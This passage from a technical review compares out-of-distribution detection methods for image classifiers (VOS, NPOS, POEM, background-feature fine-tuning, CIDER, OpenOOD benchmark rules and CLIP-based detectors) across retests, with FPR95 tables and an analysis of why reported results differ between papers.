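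NPOS led VOS by 5.3 points on ImageNet-1K in Tao and colleagues' own tests, but VOS did better in Li and Zhang's. Tao and colleagues started from CLIP, whose features already match the class names used as prototypes. Li and Zhang started from an ordinary classifier and trained only its last block of layers and a small added network. NPOS then classified 69.9% of ID images correctly, compared with 76.3% for VOS. There probably wasn't enough training for the new class loss to arrange 1,000 classes well.

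### Image backgrounds as outliers

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) retested VOS and NPOS against a method that takes its outliers from the training images. A photograph of a bird and a landscape without one may both contain branches and sky. If the classifier has learned to associate branches with birds, it may confidently classify the landscape as a bird.

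The method uses the fact that a convolutional network first computes a grid of local feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and then averages them. Ye and colleagues pass each local vector through the classification layer. If the probability of the image's true class is below a threshold (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the other datasets), they treat the region as background. Fine-tuning then penalises background vectors $z_i$ that are longer than a margin $\mu$:

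$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z_i \in S} \max\big(0,\; \lVert z_i\rVert - \mu\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of background vectors. Suppose one of them has length 5 and logits (10, 2, 1), and $\mu = 2$, so its penalty is 3. If training shortens the vector to length 2 without changing its direction, its logits shrink to (4, 0.8, 0.4), ignoring any constant terms in the final layer. The energy rises from −10.0 to −4.1, so the detector is more likely to reject an image made up of such regions.

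Fine-tuning with backgrounds lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 69.41% to 35.20% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.85% to 33.36% on ImageNet-100, though some of this improvement may come from the extra training rather than from the backgrounds. The full method, which also applies ReAct, reached 34.82% and 31.83%, compared with 45.84% and 36.13% for NPOS and 80.53% and 57.85% for VOS. On CIFAR-10, the background method scored 15.35%, which was worse than the 11.17% for TagFog, which trains on fake outlier images.

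Du and colleagues had found that background regions make poor outliers for object detection. The results don't necessarily conflict, because limiting a vector's length is much less demanding than separating background from objects. The method did best on scenes but poorly on textures, where its FPR95 was 29.98%, compared with 7.97% for SSD+, which uses no outliers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it works mainly when OOD images resemble the ID images.

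### The results by protocol

The table puts the original results beside the retests. All values are FPR95. Only values in the same row are comparable, because each row has its own network, training and test sets:

| ID data | Tested by | Protocol | Energy score | VOS | NPOS | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ming and colleagues | DenseNet-101 from scratch, 100 epochs; reduced ImageNet as pool; six test sets | 28.5% | – | – | 2.5% |
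| CIFAR-10 | Du | WideResNet-40; no real outliers; six test sets | 33.0% | 24.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Tao and colleagues | From scratch, 500 epochs; no real outliers; five test sets | – | 27.9% | 10.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhu and colleagues | WideResNet-40 fine-tuned, 10 epochs; Tiny ImageNet as pool; five test sets | 32.8% | 34.3% | – | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and Zhang | ResNet-34 fine-tuned, 20 epochs; no real outliers; five test sets | 41.9% | 42.4% | 14.4% | – |
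| CIFAR-10 | Ye and colleagues | ResNet-34; no real outliers; six test sets | 26.7% | 27.0% | 18.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ming and colleagues | As for CIFAR-10: DenseNet-101 from scratch, reduced ImageNet | 65.9% | – | – | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tao and colleagues | As for CIFAR-10: from scratch, 500 epochs | – | 68.2% | 40.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhu and colleagues | As for CIFAR-10: WideResNet-40 fine-tuned, Tiny ImageNet | 71.9% | 70.9% | – | 26.5% |
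| CIFAR-100 | Li and Zhang | As for CIFAR-10: ResNet-34 fine-tuned, 20 epochs | 60.9% | 58.6% | 51.4% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ye and colleagues | As for CIFAR-10: ResNet-34, six test sets | 69.4% | 80.5% | 45.8% | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Tao and colleagues | CLIP, last two blocks fine-tuned; no auxiliary outliers; four test sets | – | 43.2% | 37.9% | – |
| ImageNet-1K | Li and Zhang | ResNet-50, last block fine-tuned; no real outliers; four test sets | – | 46.0% | 50.4% | – |
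| ImageNet-1K | Zhu and colleagues | Fine-tuned; ImageNet-21K as pool | 71.4% | 74.0% | – | 67.8% |

In within-row comparisons, VOS improved on the energy score by 8 points in its original test on CIFAR-10. In the three later papers, which also include results on ImageNet-100 and a second network, it never improved on the energy score by more than 2.3 points and was often worse.

NPOS beat the energy score by at least 8 points in every retest that included both. But NPOS also changes the class loss, so a comparison with CIDER, which uses a similar loss but no outliers, better tests whether the outliers help. The two papers that retested both NPOS and CIDER used three datasets each, and NPOS beat CIDER in three of the six comparisons, which is only weak evidence that its outliers help.

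### Why the numbers move

Training time is one likely reason. Ten epochs of fine-tuning give POEM only ten rounds of mining, while in the original paper its detection kept improving until about epoch 80. Short training may also hurt VOS. Du and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both report 94.84% accuracy for the ordinary WideResNet and almost the same result for the energy score, so they probably started from very similar networks. Yet VOS had an FPR95 of 24.9% in one test and 34.3% in the other.

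The pool of candidate outliers also matters. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, whereas POEM originally chose 50,000 outliers from 400,000 candidates in each epoch. If it still chose 50,000, it would keep half the images and lose most of the benefit of selecting. Some Tiny ImageNet images also show CIFAR classes. Any that remained in the pool would be labelled as outliers, and POEM would tend to select those that the network scored as ambiguous.

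An average over test sets can hide opposite results on individual sets. In Li and Zhang's CIFAR-100 tests, VOS did better than NPOS on LSUN scenes, with an FPR95 of 32.5% against 54.3%. NPOS did much better on images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 91.9% against 78.6%. Adding scenes or removing house numbers would therefore favour VOS, and Zhu and colleagues left house numbers out.

The detection score can matter more than the training method. On the same ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, switching from the energy score to the k-NN distance lowered FPR95 by 19 points, nearly five times HamOS's lead over NPOS.

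Finally, researchers have less reason to tune a competing method than its inventors do. Li and Zhang ran NPOS with the settings that Tao and colleagues recommend, but NPOS is very sensitive to its settings, and values that work with one network may fail with another. The same may apply to POEM's two variances.

### OpenOOD's common rules

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tried to remove many of these differences with a shared benchmark of nearly 40 methods and a public leaderboard. It fixes the ID data, the test sets and the outliers that a method may use for training, and it adds three safeguards:

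- **Overlap with the ID classes.** The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with CIFAR.
- **Overlap between training and test outliers.** The two must come from different categories. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, which Zhang and colleagues say silently turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.
- **Separate data for tuning.** For CIFAR, methods choose their settings on 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test.

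Even a small overlap with the ID classes can distort a good result. If 5% of the images in an OOD test set show a training class, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept 95% of these. Its FPR95 would be 4.75%, which is higher than POEM's original result on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark is better suited to testing methods that use virtual outliers than methods that mine them. It provides training outliers for CIFAR and a 200-class version of ImageNet but not for ImageNet-1K, so it has no standard test of outlier mining at that scale.

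Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every dataset. They also tested what they call full-spectrum detection, where the in-distribution test images include familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as a blurry dog. The detector should still accept these images, but this was hard for all the methods they tested.

### Near-OOD tests

The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD data as images that differ from the ID data only in content, and far-OOD data as images that also differ in style or domain. For example, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD for CIFAR-10, while images of house numbers are far-OOD. Version 1.5 couldn't apply this distinction to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are too varied. It instead grouped the test sets by how hard they were to detect, so near-OOD data are harder by definition on ImageNet.

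Karzanov and Detyniecki compared VOS and two image generators with GCOS on four tasks that they regard as near-OOD. The first row is an ordinary network with the energy score, and all values are FPR95:

| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Industrial objects | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 32.50% | 80.00% | 27.69% | 81.50% |
| VOS | 18.50% | 5.00% | 70.77% | 80.00% |
| Dream-OOD | 25.50% | 80.00% | 27.69% | 89.00% |
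| NCIS | 24.50% | 10.00% | 3.08% | 85.50% |
| GCOS | 1.00% | 0.00% | 23.08% | 73.00% |

VOS made results much better on dog breeds and much worse on industrial objects, but the test sets may be very small. Every value for dog breeds is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test with 20 images, and every value for industrial objects is a multiple of 1/65, which would fit one with 65. In that case, VOS would have made 46 errors on industrial objects and the ordinary network 18, which is still a large difference.

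Two of the tasks also don't test for new classes. The unfamiliar digits are known digits in the wrong colours, and the unfamiliar industrial objects are damaged examples of known ones. A detector should reject a 3 in an unusual colour in this test, but should accept it under OpenOOD's full-spectrum rules. The dog and retinal tasks fit the usual meaning of near-OOD better, since their unfamiliar images show new breeds and new eye diseases. On the retinal scans, even GCOS accepted 73% of the unfamiliar images.

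The same paper includes several scores that need no outliers, but their results are probably not comparable with the table. The largest logit usually ranks images in much the same way as the energy score, but its AUROC on industrial objects was 55.30%, compared with 94.86% for the energy score on the ordinary network. The two rows probably come from different networks or test images.

### Methods that train on no outliers

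Whether outliers are still worth using depends on the dataset and the kind of outlier. In tests by Ye and colleagues on ImageNet-100, ReAct combined with DICE, which ignores weights that contribute little to the ID classes, had an FPR95 of 34.75%, slightly better than NPOS (36.13%), and required no extra training. On CIFAR-100, the same combination had an FPR95 of 65.61%, 20 points worse than NPOS.

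Training on real outliers has a clearer advantage on small images. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the best method that used no outliers was the Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 was 52.90%, about twice that of any method that trained on unmixed real outliers. On ImageNet, outlier exposure beat ODIN by less than 6 points, and part of that lead may come from its more accurate classifier.

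On ImageNet-1K, NegLabel and CSP, two of the SynOOD baselines that use the vision-language model CLIP, had FPR95 values of 25.40% and 17.51% without training on any outliers. On the same four kinds of OOD images, HamOS had an FPR95 of 44.59% with a ResNet-50, or 25.55% with the Scale score. The protocols differed, and CLIP was trained on far more images than the ResNet-50, probably including many like those in the test sets. Still, for someone who only wants a working detector for everyday photographs, starting from CLIP looks more promising than adding virtual outliers to an ordinary classifier.

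The advantage is much less certain for near-OOD images. On the OpenOOD benchmark, NegLabel wrongly accepted about three quarters of them as in-distribution, and SynOOD only slightly fewer.
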